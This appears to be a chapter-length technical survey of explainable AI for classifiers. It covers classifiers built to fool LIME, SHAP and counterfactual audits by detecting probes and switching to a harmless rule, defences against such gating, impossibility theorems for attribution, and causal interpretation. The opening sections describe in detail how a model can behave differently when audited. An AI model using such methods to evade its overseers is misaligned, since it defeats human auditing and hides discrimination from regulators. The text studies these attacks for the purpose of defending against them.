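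SHAP was harder to fool when the harmless rule used two invented columns. Race was then displaced as the top-ranked feature in only 67 per cent of cases on COMPAS and 71 per cent on Communities and Crime. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's completeness property, which tends to divide the score among several features when no single one explains it. A modest share assigned to race can then be enough to rank it first.

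The last column of the table shows how much misleading SHAP reduced the classifier's agreement with the discriminatory rule. The invented column agrees with that rule about half the time by chance, so disagreement on 25 per cent of Communities and Crime cases suggests that the gate misclassified roughly half the real communities as probes. That figure may not be typical. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) rebuilt the classifiers in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, and their versions aimed at SHAP agreed with the discriminatory rule on 97 to 99 per cent of Communities and Crime cases and 83 per cent of German Credit cases.

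The deception depends on how well the gate separates probes from real records. Slack and colleagues varied this on COMPAS, measuring the separation by F1 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the gate could not separate them adequately, both LIME and SHAP ranked race first. SHAP's explanations began to change gradually at an F1 of about 0.45. Misleading LIME took a higher F1, but it was very easy above 0.8. Classifiers aimed at LIME still misled it when its kernel width was varied over a wide range, but they were ineffective against SHAP.

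These classifiers were also easy to expose without an explanation method. An auditor with their decisions on the COMPAS data could count the high-risk labels in each racial group and find that nearly all the African-American defendants were labeled high-risk and almost no other defendants were. A subtler rule that gave race some weight among other features would be harder to catch, since the groups' rates of high-risk labels might differ for other reasons. The experiments do not show how well a gate hides such a rule.

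### Searches that miss the nearest counterfactual

Some auditors use counterfactuals to check whether recourse is equally hard for two groups. They find a counterfactual for each refused person, use its distance from the person to measure the difficulty of recourse, and compare the groups' averages. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) built neural networks that seem fair by this measure but offer one group much easier recourse after a small change to the input.

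On Communities and Crime, the groups were communities with mostly black residents and all other communities, and the favourable outcome was a prediction of low violent crime. Slack and colleagues built a network for each of four search methods. The table gives the average costs.

| Search method | Mostly black | Others | Others, after the small change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 |
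| The same, favouring fewer changes | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 |
| Guided by typical cases | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 |
| DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 |

With Wachter and colleagues' method, the changes the favoured group needed for recourse shrank by a factor of 20, and with the other three methods by factors of 2.3 to 4.5. On German Credit, where the favoured group was men, the four factors were between 1.8 and 2.2. The networks were at most about three percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones.

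The costs in the last column are measured from the original input to the counterfactual, so the low-cost recourse already existed and the first search missed it. These methods start at the original input and move in steps that lower their objective, so they can stop at a local minimum, a point lower than those around it but not the lowest overall.

Suppose a refused applicant stands near the top of a ridge. The valley to the east holds a counterfactual at a distance of 2, and the valley to the west holds one at 35. If she starts one step west of the top, the search goes west and returns the counterfactual at 35. Moving her starting point two steps east makes it return the nearer one. The distance penalty makes the eastern valley lower, but a search that only moves downhill never compares the two. Slack and colleagues trained their networks so that members of the favoured group started on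 the wrong side of such ridges, and the company knew which small change would move them to the other side.

In one example, changing a man's age by half a year gave him much easier recourse. Other changes were larger. On the standardised data, where 1 is one standard deviation, the changes to all the features added up to 0.80 for Wachter and colleagues' method on Communities and Crime, which has 99 features. For the version of their method that favours fewer changes, they added up to 2.50 on German Credit, where the search used only seven features.

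Checking whether the counterfactuals are realistic wouldn't expose the networks. On Communities and Crime, the counterfactuals found before the change were only slightly less realistic than those found for an ordinary network, and the ones found after the change were more realistic.

Starting the search from a different point can help. Slack and colleagues built further networks to mislead versions of Wachter and colleagues' method with other starting points. Starting from the average of the favourably classified cases hardly helped, since counterfactuals were still 16.9 times closer after the change. A random start cut this to 4.3 times, and adding random noise to the person's own position cut it to 1.2 times. With the noise, the search also found much closer counterfactuals for both groups before the change, at average distances of 11.7 and 10.3. This defence also makes it harder to manipulate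 the network without losing accuracy, which fell to 75.3 per cent, from 80.9 with the usual start.

The manipulation was less effective when the search could change fewer features or when the network was smaller, but cutting the network's parameters to a quarter also lowered its accuracy from 80 to 72 per cent.

The company has to know which search method the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues consider this realistic because regulators often publish their tests, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does. They leave open whether a network built to mislead one search would also mislead another. They also call for searches guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual. Mohammadi and colleagues' exact search can guarantee this, but the auditor needs the network's weights, which a company trying to mislead the auditor may refuse to provide.

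### Realistic probes

The most direct defence against a gated classifier is to make probes that look real. ManifoldShap does this by discarding unrealistic splices, and in the test described earlier it usually ranked race first. Carmichael and Scheirer review three other methods that have reduced the effect of gating. Neighbourhood SHAP fills in missing values from cases similar to the applicant's. EMaP alters inputs in directions that better preserve the shape of the data. CLIME, a version of LIME, samples only inputs that satisfy rules written by an expert, such as a rule that men cannot be recorded as pregnant.

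These methods need only black-box access to the model, but they also need independent knowledge of what real cases look like. CLIME needs an expert and works only on data with discrete values. The other methods need representative records, and a regulator who gets those from the company has to trust that it did not hand-pick them. Carmichael and Scheirer add that it is unclear how Neighbourhood SHAP's explanations compare in quality with ordinary SHAP's, or whether they keep SHAP's guaranteed properties.

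Probes don't need to be perfectly realistic, because a gate that too often confuses them with real inputs is useless to the company. Depending on how it treats doubtful inputs, the gate either applies the discriminatory rule to probes, which reveals the rule, or applies the harmless rule to many real people.

### Looking for inconsistent decisions

Carmichael and Scheirer's own defence looks for the switch between the two rules. The auditor first collects realistic cases and gets the model's decisions on them. For each probe, she finds the 15 most similar realistic cases and compares the distance to those with the same decision as the probe, $d_{\text{same}}$, with the distance to those with a different one, $d_{\text{other}}$:

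$$\text{score} = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{same}} + d_{\text{other}}}$$

If the model refuses a probe, and the refused cases are at a distance of 3 while the approved ones are at 1, the score is 0.25. A low score means the decision is surprising given the model's decisions for similar people. The score is zero if none of the 15 cases received the same decision as the probe.

One surprising decision is weak evidence, so the auditor compares the scores of all the probes with those of realistic cases she has set aside. The test statistic is roughly the average score of the realistic cases minus the average score of the probes. Carmichael and Scheirer tried the test on three honest and five gated classifiers for each explanation method.

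| Probes from | Drop, honest classifiers | Drop, gated classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 |
| LIME | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 |

They report that the test caught every gated classifier without a false alarm. Any threshold from 0 to 0.12 would have achieved this for SHAP, but LIME required one between 0.11 and 0.12. An auditor would have to choose the threshold before knowing which classifiers were gated, and the averages varied by about 0.01 between repeated trials, so a perfect result with LIME could easily be luck.

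The honest classifiers were also unusually easy to recognise because they applied the same simple rule to every input. Hooker and Mentch found that ordinary forests and neural networks can behave erratically away from their training data, so these models might trigger false alarms. The experiments don't measure how often this would happen.

The auditor can also use these scores to repair an explanation. She discards probes with low scores, generates new ones until she has enough, and fits LIME or SHAP to the probes she kept. On COMPAS, this brought race back to the top of most explanations. The repair fell short in one case, LIME on Communities and Crime with one invented column, where race appeared more often in second place but not in first. The detection test still flagged that classifier.

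The auditor needs only the model's final decisions, not its scores, and doesn't need many realistic cases. On COMPAS, the test performed almost as well with 10 per cent of the records, and its results became consistent with about 1,000 probes. But Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that realistic cases can be expensive to collect and that queries may cost money. The auditor should also send probes slowly so that the company doesn't notice the audit. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test a company that uses its gate only some of the time, which would be harder to detect.

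### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) tried to combine the strengths of LIME and SHAP in *SHLIME*. They repeated the COMPAS experiment with nearly identical results. LIME again failed late but suddenly, while SHAP failed early but gradually. They then multiplied each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. The product's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the gate reached an F1 of about 0.75, then declined gradually.

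This defence requires the least from the auditor, only what LIME and SHAP already need, but it has the weakest evidence. Chauhan and colleagues admit that they tested the product only against gates aimed at LIME or SHAP, not at the combination, so the comparison with the separate methods isn't fair. They also didn't test how well the product explains ordinary models.

Multiplying LIME and SHAP values seems a poor choice in any case, because a feature needs a large value from both methods to get a large product. A company that reduces race's LIME value to zero also reduces the product to zero, whatever its SHAP value. Reading the two explanations side by side would show any disagreement between them, which is a useful warning.

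### Scoring explanations against real decisions

Another approach is to accept explanations from any source and test them on real cases. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a test, called AXE. It assumes that people who are alike in a feature that matters should tend to get the same decision from the model. AXE finds the real cases nearest to the applicant on only the features that an explanation ranks highest, then uses the model's decisions on those cases to predict the model's decision on the applicant. The explanation's score is the share of such predictions that are correct.

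Rawal and colleagues illustrate this with a model that approves anyone whose first feature is positive and ignores the second. The data form four clusters, one for each combination of positive and negative values. For an applicant with two positive values, the nearest cases on the first feature were all approved, so an explanation that names the first feature scores about 1. The nearest cases on the second feature include about as many approvals as refusals, so an explanation that names the second feature scores about 0.5.

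A more common test changes the feature that an explanation ranks first and measures how much the output moves. In the same example, a small change to either feature leaves the decision unchanged, so both explanations score zero. A change large enough to cross the boundary is more likely to produce an unrealistic input. The test then has the same weakness as LIME and SHAP, because a gated classifier applies the harmless rule to unrealistic inputs.

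Rawal and colleagues checked this on ten gated classifiers, using the same three datasets. AXE always scored the explanation that named race or gender (0.955 to 1.000) above those that named the innocuous features (0.680 to 0.765). Two tests that alter inputs failed in half of their 20 comparisons. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) presents the same results in a discussion of models that make similar predictions in different ways.

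The perfect record is less impressive than it sounds, because the decisions on real cases depended almost entirely on race or gender. Decisions on people of the same race or gender were therefore bound to predict them well. Counting the high-risk labels by race would have revealed the same dependence. Rawal and colleagues also wrote the competing explanations by hand, making one set that always put race or gender first and others that didn't, but an auditor whose LIME and SHAP explanations both omit race would have to think of race herself. The absolute scores are hard to interpret too, since even invented columns unrelated to race scored above 0.7.

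Like the conditional value function, AXE depends only on real cases, so it cannot show whether the model uses a feature or only something correlated with it.

In return, AXE makes no artificial inputs for a gate to detect. The auditor needs real cases, including their sensitive feature, and the model's decisions on them. If she submits the cases herself, the company can't change the decisions she sees without risking changes to its customers' decisions. If the company supplies the decisions, she has to trust that it really made them.

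### What an innocuous explanation can certify

A single gated classifier is enough to refute the claim that a model must be fair if LIME or SHAP finds no role for race, since a company could deliberately produce that explanation for a model that uses only race. The company wouldn't always need a gate, since Frye and colleagues reduced the average attribution for sex to zero while leaving almost all of a network's predictions unchanged. The counterfactual results refute the similar claim that recourse must be fair if both groups need equally large changes on average, because the search may simply have failed equally for both.

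Researchers built all of these models to deceive a particular kind of test, so the experiments don't show that ordinary classifiers conceal which features they use. Nor do they estimate how many companies have built deceptive models. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on real cases and does nothing to make a model switch to a harmless rule when someone probes it. An ordinary model's scores on unrealistic inputs can still distort an explanation, but they don't systematically make the model look free of discrimination.

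The risk therefore depends on who controls the model and what they gain from a favorable explanation. A bank's engineer who explains a classifier she trained can mostly disregard gating. A regulator who receives that classifier from the bank, with a chart in which gender has no effect, should at least compare its decisions for real men and women.

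## What an explanation reveals about the rest of the model

Suppose an honest lender gives a refused applicant exactly computed SHAP values of −0.2 for her income and zero for her savings. She may conclude that a higher income would raise her score and that her savings make no difference. Both conclusions are predictions about applications that nobody has submitted. Even a correct explanation can be a poor basis for such predictions, and how poor depends on what else she knows about the classifier.

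### A negative attribution on a rising curve

A model with one feature can show the problem. Let $f(x) = x^2 - x$, and suppose the background data contain the values $\pm\sqrt{0.75}$ (about ±0.87) in equal numbers. The input to explain is $x = 1$, where the output is 0.

The outputs at the two background values are −0.12 and 1.62, which average 0.75. By completeness, the only feature gets an attribution of 0 − 0.75 = −0.75. But the slope of the curve at 1 is $2x - 1 = +1$. Someone who took the negative attribution to mean that $x$ was too high would lower it to 0.9, which reduces the output to −0.09. Raising it to 1.1 would have increased the output to 0.11.

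The attribution and the slope disagree because the slope depends only on the outputs for inputs near 1, while the attribution also depends on the outputs at the background values. Changing the curve around −0.87 but not near 1 could therefore change the attribution without affecting the slope.

| Output at −0.87 | Average output | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.62 | 0.75 | −0.75 | +1 |
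| 0.12 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| −1.38 | −0.75 | +0.75 | +1 |

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such cases are not rare, using the family of curves $ax^n - x$, which includes the original curve. They draw $a$ at random from a standard normal distribution and find that the attribution and the slope have different signs more than a quarter of the time. With $n = 2$ and the two background values above, the signs differ whenever $a$ is between 0.5 and 4, or in about 31 per cent of draws.

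### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general result for complete and linear attribution methods. These include SHAP with the marginal value function and integrated gradients, a method that adds up a model's gradients along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one.

The theorem requires two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that some of the background data lie outside the range the user is asking about. If the applicant asks about raises and cuts of up to £5,000, a single background applicant with a very different income can be enough. The second is that the model could be any member of a fairly rich class of functions. Whatever the model does near the input, the class must contain functions that do the same there and are piecewise linear outside. Neural networks made of on-off units satisfy this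 assumption, because they are piecewise linear and a network of moderate size can reproduce any piecewise linear function.

The theorem treats the applicant's question as a choice between two claims, for example that raising her income would raise her score and that it would lower it. Her test can be any rule for choosing between them on the basis of the attributions. Specificity is the probability that she accepts the first claim when it is true. Sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when the second is true. Each is the lowest such probability over all the models for which the claim holds, so a rule that works for most models and fails for one gets no credit for the others. The result is

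$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip reaches this limit, with a specificity and sensitivity of 0.5 each. Always rejecting the first claim also reaches it, with a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Therefore, no rule for reading the attributions is guaranteed to do better than ignoring them.

The proof extends the idea in the table. It starts with any behaviour near the input and any number as the desired attribution. Outside that range, the function continues in a straight line, with its slope chosen so that the average output over the background data produces the desired attribution. Linearity allows this to be done for one feature at a time. Two models can therefore both give income an attribution of zero, even though near the applicant the score rises with income in one and falls in the other. The applicant sees the same number in both cases, so her rule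 gives each answer with the same probability for both models. Raising its specificity on the first model lowers its sensitivity on the second by the same amount.

An attribution of zero therefore doesn't show that the output is insensitive to a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials in which Liu and co-authors took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain enrolment rules had no effect on the measure of survival. The theorem shows that the values alone couldn't establish this conclusion, though it doesn't show that the conclusion was false.

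Asking about a smaller range doesn't help, because distant background data still affect the attribution. A gradient doesn't depend on background data, and the same paper proves that a gradient can always distinguish a model that responds to a feature from one that barely does, if the range is small enough. The theorem also doesn't apply when the user knows that the model is linear. In that case, dividing a SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average gives the coefficient, unless the distance is zero. The theorem doesn't cover the conditional value function either, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect a different proof to give similar results.

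### Tests on trained networks

A worst-case theorem may have little bearing on the models people actually train, because its proof uses functions designed to defeat the test, and ordinary training might never produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. Five datasets were tabular, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone, and three contained images. They explained each network's predictions on 20 test examples.

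The researchers used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would give a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They checked these predictions by moving one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10 per cent of its range and recording the outputs. They tried 40 cut-offs for each prediction, so an unlucky cut-off can't explain the results.

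SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, three methods that examine only the neighbourhood of the input sometimes did much better: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of slightly altered copies of the input) and LIME. But they failed in many other cases, and on images every method performed close to random guessing.

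The good results for LIME don't apply to the standard software for tables. In these experiments, LIME fitted a line to small random changes around the input without sorting the values into bins. This version is similar to SmoothGrad. The image results may not matter much to most users either, because each feature was a single pixel and few people need to know what a slight change to one pixel would do.

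The test of direction is arguably unfair to SHAP, since a SHAP value compares an input with the average and isn't meant to show which way to change a feature. But people do read the sign that way, including in published work that the paper cites. SHAP's poor results on sensitivity are harder to excuse, because most readers would expect a large attribution to mean that the output depends on that feature.

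### SHAP rankings inside a language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared SHAP rankings with measured effects inside GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The features in this study are patterns of activity in one layer of the model rather than words. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, represents the layer's activity as a combination of 32,768 such patterns, most of them inactive at any moment and many recognisable to a person.

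They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using these patterns, and ranked the patterns by their SHAP values for the probe. They then strengthened one pattern at a time inside the language model and measured how much this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

Across 116 patterns, the rank correlation between the size of the SHAP value and the size of the effect was 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network. The correlation for the direction of the effect was not statistically significant for either probe. SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed much better with one another, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 for the neural-network probe. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that they have found what affects the language model.

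Part of the mismatch may arise because SHAP explained the probe, while the study measured effects on the language model, which may not use the same patterns. The result for direction has a further problem. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each pattern's SHAP values over 2,000 sentences. For a linear probe, this average equals the pattern's weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activity in those sentences and in 100 background sentences. Both sets were random samples from the same collection of reviews, so the sign of the difference is mostly due to chance. The probe's raw weights don't depend on that difference, and they did predict the direction of the effects, with a correlation of 0.41.

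SHAP values for individual sentences are a fairer test of direction. They did better than the averages, but their correlations with the measured effects were only about 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.10 for the neural network.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested SHAP on sentences they had edited, so they knew what had changed the sentiment. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP scored 0.792 at picking out the patterns whose activity had changed, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they instead deleted the only word that expressed a sentiment, it scored 0.520. They suggest that a deletion affects many patterns, changing each too little to detect. All these results come from one small model, one layer and one task.

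### When an explanation narrows the possibilities

The impossibility theorem concerns complete and linear methods. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of explanations, including gradients and counterfactuals, and examines whether each one gives its recipient any new information about the model.

Suppose the applicant knows that the model belongs to some class, such as decision trees with at most three levels of questions. Once she learns her score, only the trees that give her that score remain possible. Once she receives the explanation, only those that would also produce that explanation remain. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if the remaining set is strictly less complex than the one before it. They measure the complexity of a set $\mathcal{F}$ by its Rademacher complexity:

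$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\max_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \bigl(s_1\,g(z_1) + \dots + s_n\,g(z_n)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are random inputs, and each $s_i$ is a label of +1 or −1 chosen by a coin flip. The formula measures how well the best-matching function in the set fits the random labels, averaged over many draws. If outputs range from −1 to 1, a set that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1, and a set with one function has a complexity of 0.

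An explanation can rule out some models without being informative. A decision tree's output is flat between its thresholds, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the slope is zero at the applicant's income rules out the trees with a threshold exactly there, but the remaining trees can fit random labels just as well as the full set could. An explanation that only repeats the score is accurate but even less informative. For a linear model, by contrast, the score and the slopes together determine the whole function.

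The table gives the main results. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above £40,000 and savings above £5,000", together with the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same decision as the applicant.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function whose slopes are bounded and change slowly |
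| SHAP (marginal) | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | a tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

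The result for SHAP is surprising because SHAP uses outputs from all over the input space. It holds because, apart from the average output, a SHAP explanation depends only on inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant, such as her income to the penny. If features are continuous, a random person almost never shares a value with her. A deep enough tree can isolate the inputs that do in tiny leaves, and its scores for everyone else can be anything that keeps the average the same. The result holds even for sums of deep trees that each use one feature, for which SHAP recovers every feature's contribution exactly. The applicant learns how much her own income contributes, but nothing about how much an income £1 higher would contribute.

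A tree limited to three levels has at most eight leaves, so it can't isolate the applicant's values and also fit many other cases. Completeness gives the model's average output, and a small tree that fits certain labels can't also have that average.

A nearest counterfactual is informative because it describes a whole region. If the nearest approved application is at a distance of 1, the model refuses every closer application. Most search methods can't guarantee that they have found the nearest one, so their results establish the decision for only one other application. An anchor without exceptions also describes a region. Both results hold for very complex models, so the paper's title is too sweeping.

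### What the provider could add

Knowing a limit on how fast a model's score can change isn't enough to make a gradient informative about other inputs. Suppose a refused applicant has a score of 0.40 and needs more than 0.50. She learns from the gradient that, at her present income, the score rises at a rate of 0.03 per £1,000. If she otherwise knows only that the score never rises or falls faster than 0.05 per £1,000, a £5,000 raise could give her any score from 0.15 to 0.65. The slope might change just above her income, so she could have worked out the same range without the explanation.

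Suppose she also knows that the slope changes by at most 0.002 for each £1,000. After the £5,000 raise, her score must be between 0.525 and 0.575, so she would be approved. The range of possible scores widens as the raise grows, and a £30,000 raise could leave her with any score from 0.40 to 1.

The provider could supply this kind of knowledge with the explanation. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient is informative for any function with bounded slopes if the provider also states how little the gradient varies within a certain distance of the input. They doubt that explanations without such additions could satisfy rules like Article 86 of the AI Act.

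An explanation can be useful without being informative about the rest of the model. A loan applicant who is told that an income of £45,000 would have been enough has a definite target, even if the model is a deep decision tree. But she can't infer that £46,000 would also be enough. She could infer this for every higher income if the lender also guaranteed that extra income never lowers the score.

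The definition also measures only whether an explanation reveals anything, not how much. An explanation that barely reduces the complexity counts as informative, and Günther and colleagues leave open how slowly slopes must change before gradients become useful in practice. They analyse one explanation at a time, and say that collecting more doesn't help if each is uninformative but could help a great deal if each reveals a little.

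### How much data an auditor needs

An auditor who doubts an explanation can compare it with the model's decisions on other people. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study how many cases this takes. They describe an explanation as a region around one person and a simple rule meant to imitate the model there. Anchors have this form, and LIME and gradients have it implicitly. SHAP doesn't, because it is unclear which region or rule a set of Shapley values describes.

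Their auditor receives a random sample of people, with the model's decision and an explanation for each. She wants to estimate how many of the explanations are bad, meaning that the explanation's rule disagrees with the model for more than a chosen share of the people in its region. To judge any one explanation, she needs to see other people from the same region.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor needs more data to check explanations that cover smaller regions. With many features, the regions tend to be tiny. For example, a region that includes the middle half of the population on each of 20 independent features contains only about one person in a million. Even with 100,000 cases, the auditor would probably find nobody else in it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users who pool their decisions and explanations can't verify such explanations, and that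 a dishonest provider could invent them without being caught this way. Even an explanation that passed the audit might not be honest, because it could match the model locally and still mislead in some other way.

The difficulty comes largely from having to wait for cases to turn up by chance. An auditor who can submit her own inputs could draw 300 from inside the region. If the rule matched the model's output on all of them, she could be 95 per cent confident that the two differ on less than 1 per cent of such inputs. But this result would apply to real people only if the inputs she generated were realistic.

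### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can submit inputs may not need an explanation to predict the model's behaviour. If the applicant wants to know whether £5,000 more income would have led to approval, one query with the new income is enough to find out. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then evaluating the model at enough inputs to answer it.

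They work out how many queries are needed to tell whether the output responds to a feature at all. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature, and the user wants to detect any response of at least 0.01 within a change of 0.05. For one feature, three queries are enough, one in the middle of each third of the range. A response that large can't fall to zero less than 0.01 from its peak, and every point in the range is closer than that to a query. A SHAP value can't provide the same guarantee, however it is interpreted.

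The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 random queries would detect a response more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. Their formula overstates the chance of detecting a response confined to a corner of the range, which random queries can easily miss. A grid with three values per feature would find any such response with $3^{10}$ = 59,049 queries. For 20 features, the grid would need about 3.5 billion.

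Direct queries also require the user to know what to ask. Few people would have thought to ask whether a classifier of posts about religion relied on the word "Posting", but LIME's explanation included it. An attribution can suggest such a possibility, and the user can then test it by removing the word from many posts and checking whether the predictions change.

### Training a model to support its explanations

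Developers can also train a model so that certain explanations predict its behaviour. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. During training, the model repeatedly reconstructs texts in which random tokens (words or parts of words) have been replaced by a mask. Masked text is therefore the kind of input the model was trained on, unlike the placeholders that disturb ordinary classifiers.

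The attribution for a token is the change in the model's score for a particular output when a mask replaces that token:

$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(\mathbf{x}) - \ell_y(\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i})$$

where $\ell_y$ is the score for output $y$ and $\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}$ is the text with token $i$ masked. Madsen and colleagues require a faithful attribution to predict the effect of a change and the change itself to be of a kind that the model met in training. Masking one token meets both conditions.

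The model also has a layer of named concepts, such as sports or tourism. The score for each output is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder. An analyst who knows a concept's contribution can therefore predict how much the score will change if she removes it from that sum. The concept's name can still mislead her even though the arithmetic is right, because a concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender.

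Guide Labs, assessing its own product, reports that the model comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Madsen and colleagues limit the guarantee to specified kinds of attribution and don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

Even for those attributions, the effect of one change may not predict the effect of several, for example when two sentences state the same fact. The user would have to query the model with both sentences masked to measure their combined effect, but the model's training makes the result easier to trust.

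## From changed inputs to causal claims

An analyst raises the income entry on a refused loan application by £10,000 and changes nothing else. The classifier now approves the application. It follows from this experiment that the income entry affects the classifier's output. People could also read into the result that the classifier works by a certain internal process, or that higher incomes make people more likely to repay, but neither claim follows from the experiment.

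| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The entry changes the output | Typing in a higher income turns this refusal into an approval | Two queries that differ only in income |
| The model works by a certain process | The program adds up a weighted total and compares it with a threshold | The code, or experiments on quantities inside the program |
| The feature causes the outcome | Earning more makes people likelier to repay | Experiments on people, or data about them plus assumptions about what else affects repayment |

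### Two programs that always agree

The lender in the earlier example approves anyone for whom 2 × income + savings is at least 10, with income in units of £10,000 and savings in units of £5,000. One program computes this total and compares it with 10. Another looks up the decision in an enormous table and contains no formula, because its programmer worked out and stored the decision for every possible pair of entries in advance.

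The two programs make the same decision on every application, so an analyst can't tell them apart by querying them without also timing their responses. LIME and SHAP don't help, because both depend only on outputs.

Changing the programs from inside reveals the difference. For an applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 2, the first program computes a total of 8. If an engineer overwrites the 8 with a 10, the program approves the applicant. The second program never computes a total, so there is nothing to overwrite. Evidence about how a program reaches its decision has to come from this kind of experiment or from reading the code.

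Claims about what affects repayment need evidence about people. *Position* (Karimi, 2026) describes several causal structures that can produce similar statistical associations. Income might affect repayment indirectly, for example by helping people cover an unexpected bill. Or a stable job might lead to both a higher income and more reliable repayment, without either affecting the other. A classifier trained on past loans would learn to favour high incomes in both cases, so querying it can't show which is true.

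In another of Karimi's structures, two factors both affect a third. This creates an association between the two only when the third determines which cases are in the data. Lenders' records are often selected this way, because they show repayment only for people the lender approved. Under the rule above, an approved borrower with a low income must have high savings, so income and savings can be negatively correlated among borrowers even if they are unrelated in the population.

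### Causes as things that make a difference

The philosopher James Woodward's account of causation suits experiments on inputs well. *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* (Baron, 2023) slightly adapts Woodward's definition. In this version, $X$ is a direct cause of $Y$, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some possible intervention on $X$ would change $Y$ or the probabilities of $Y$'s values while the other variables in the set stay fixed. An intervention sets $X$ directly, overriding whatever normally determines it.

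By this definition, a single query can identify a cause. Raising the applicant's income from 3 to 4 reverses the decision, so income is a cause of the program's output. A query that leaves the decision unchanged proves much less. Raising income only to 3.5 would still lead to a refusal, and an analyst who stopped there would wrongly conclude that income made no difference.

Woodward requires more of an explanation than of a cause, because an explanation also needs a generalisation that connects cause and effect and continues to hold over a range of changes. In *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, Buijsman (2022) applies this requirement to black-box models and defines an explanation as a generalisation that shows what happens in counterfactual cases. On this account, one generalisation is deeper than another if it is more accurate, has a broader scope or uses more abstract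 variables.

The successful query doesn't meet this standard, because it compares only two incomes at one level of savings. With many more queries, the analyst might find the rule that income must be at least (10 − savings)/2. That is the right kind of generalisation, although she would still be inferring it from the cases she had tried.

SHAP averages many comparisons. With the marginal value function, each comparison sets some inputs and takes the others from the background data. Janzing and co-authors argued that it therefore measures the effect of an intervention on the model. If a feature's exact attribution isn't zero, changing that feature alone must have changed the output in at least one comparison. The feature is therefore a cause of the output for some values of the other features, but possibly not for the applicant's own.

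In the expression "1 OR 1", each value has an attribution of 1/8, but changing either one alone leaves the result at 1. Woodward's definition allows the other variables to be fixed "at some value", so each 1 is a cause, because changing it would change the result if the other were 0. Baron takes "some value" to mean their actual values, so by his test neither 1 is a cause by itself, though the two together are.

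A feature with an attribution of zero may still be a cause of the model's output. A non-zero attribution doesn't establish a cause when it is computed with the conditional value function, which can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Averaging also discards details that Woodward's generalisation has to include, such as how large a change in income must be to alter the output, and at what level of savings it does so.

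### Whether counterfactuals give causal understanding

Baron applies his test to Sara, a 25-year-old loan applicant with an income of 60,000 and savings of 20,000. A search finds three changes that would reverse the bank's refusal: 4,000 more income, 4,000 more savings, or being six years younger. Each changes only one entry, so income, savings and age all caused the refusal. When a counterfactual changes several entries, Baron treats the group as the cause and each entry as part of it.

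He concludes that counterfactual explanations always provide some causal information about the model, but not necessarily all of it. His second applicant, Alex, suspects the bank refused him because of his race. Suppose that changing his race alone would have reversed the decision, but the bank measures distance so that a change of race is always larger than any other change. The nearest counterfactual will then never include a change of race, so Alex can't tell from it whether he has grounds to contest the decision.

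The guarantee of some causal information is weaker than it sounds, because Baron's definition of a part is too broad. He counts a feature as part of a cause if it is a cause in combination with others but not alone. Suppose a counterfactual adds £10,000 of income and two pets, and the model ignores pets. The two changes together reverse the decision, and adding the pets alone does not, so the pets would count as part of the cause.

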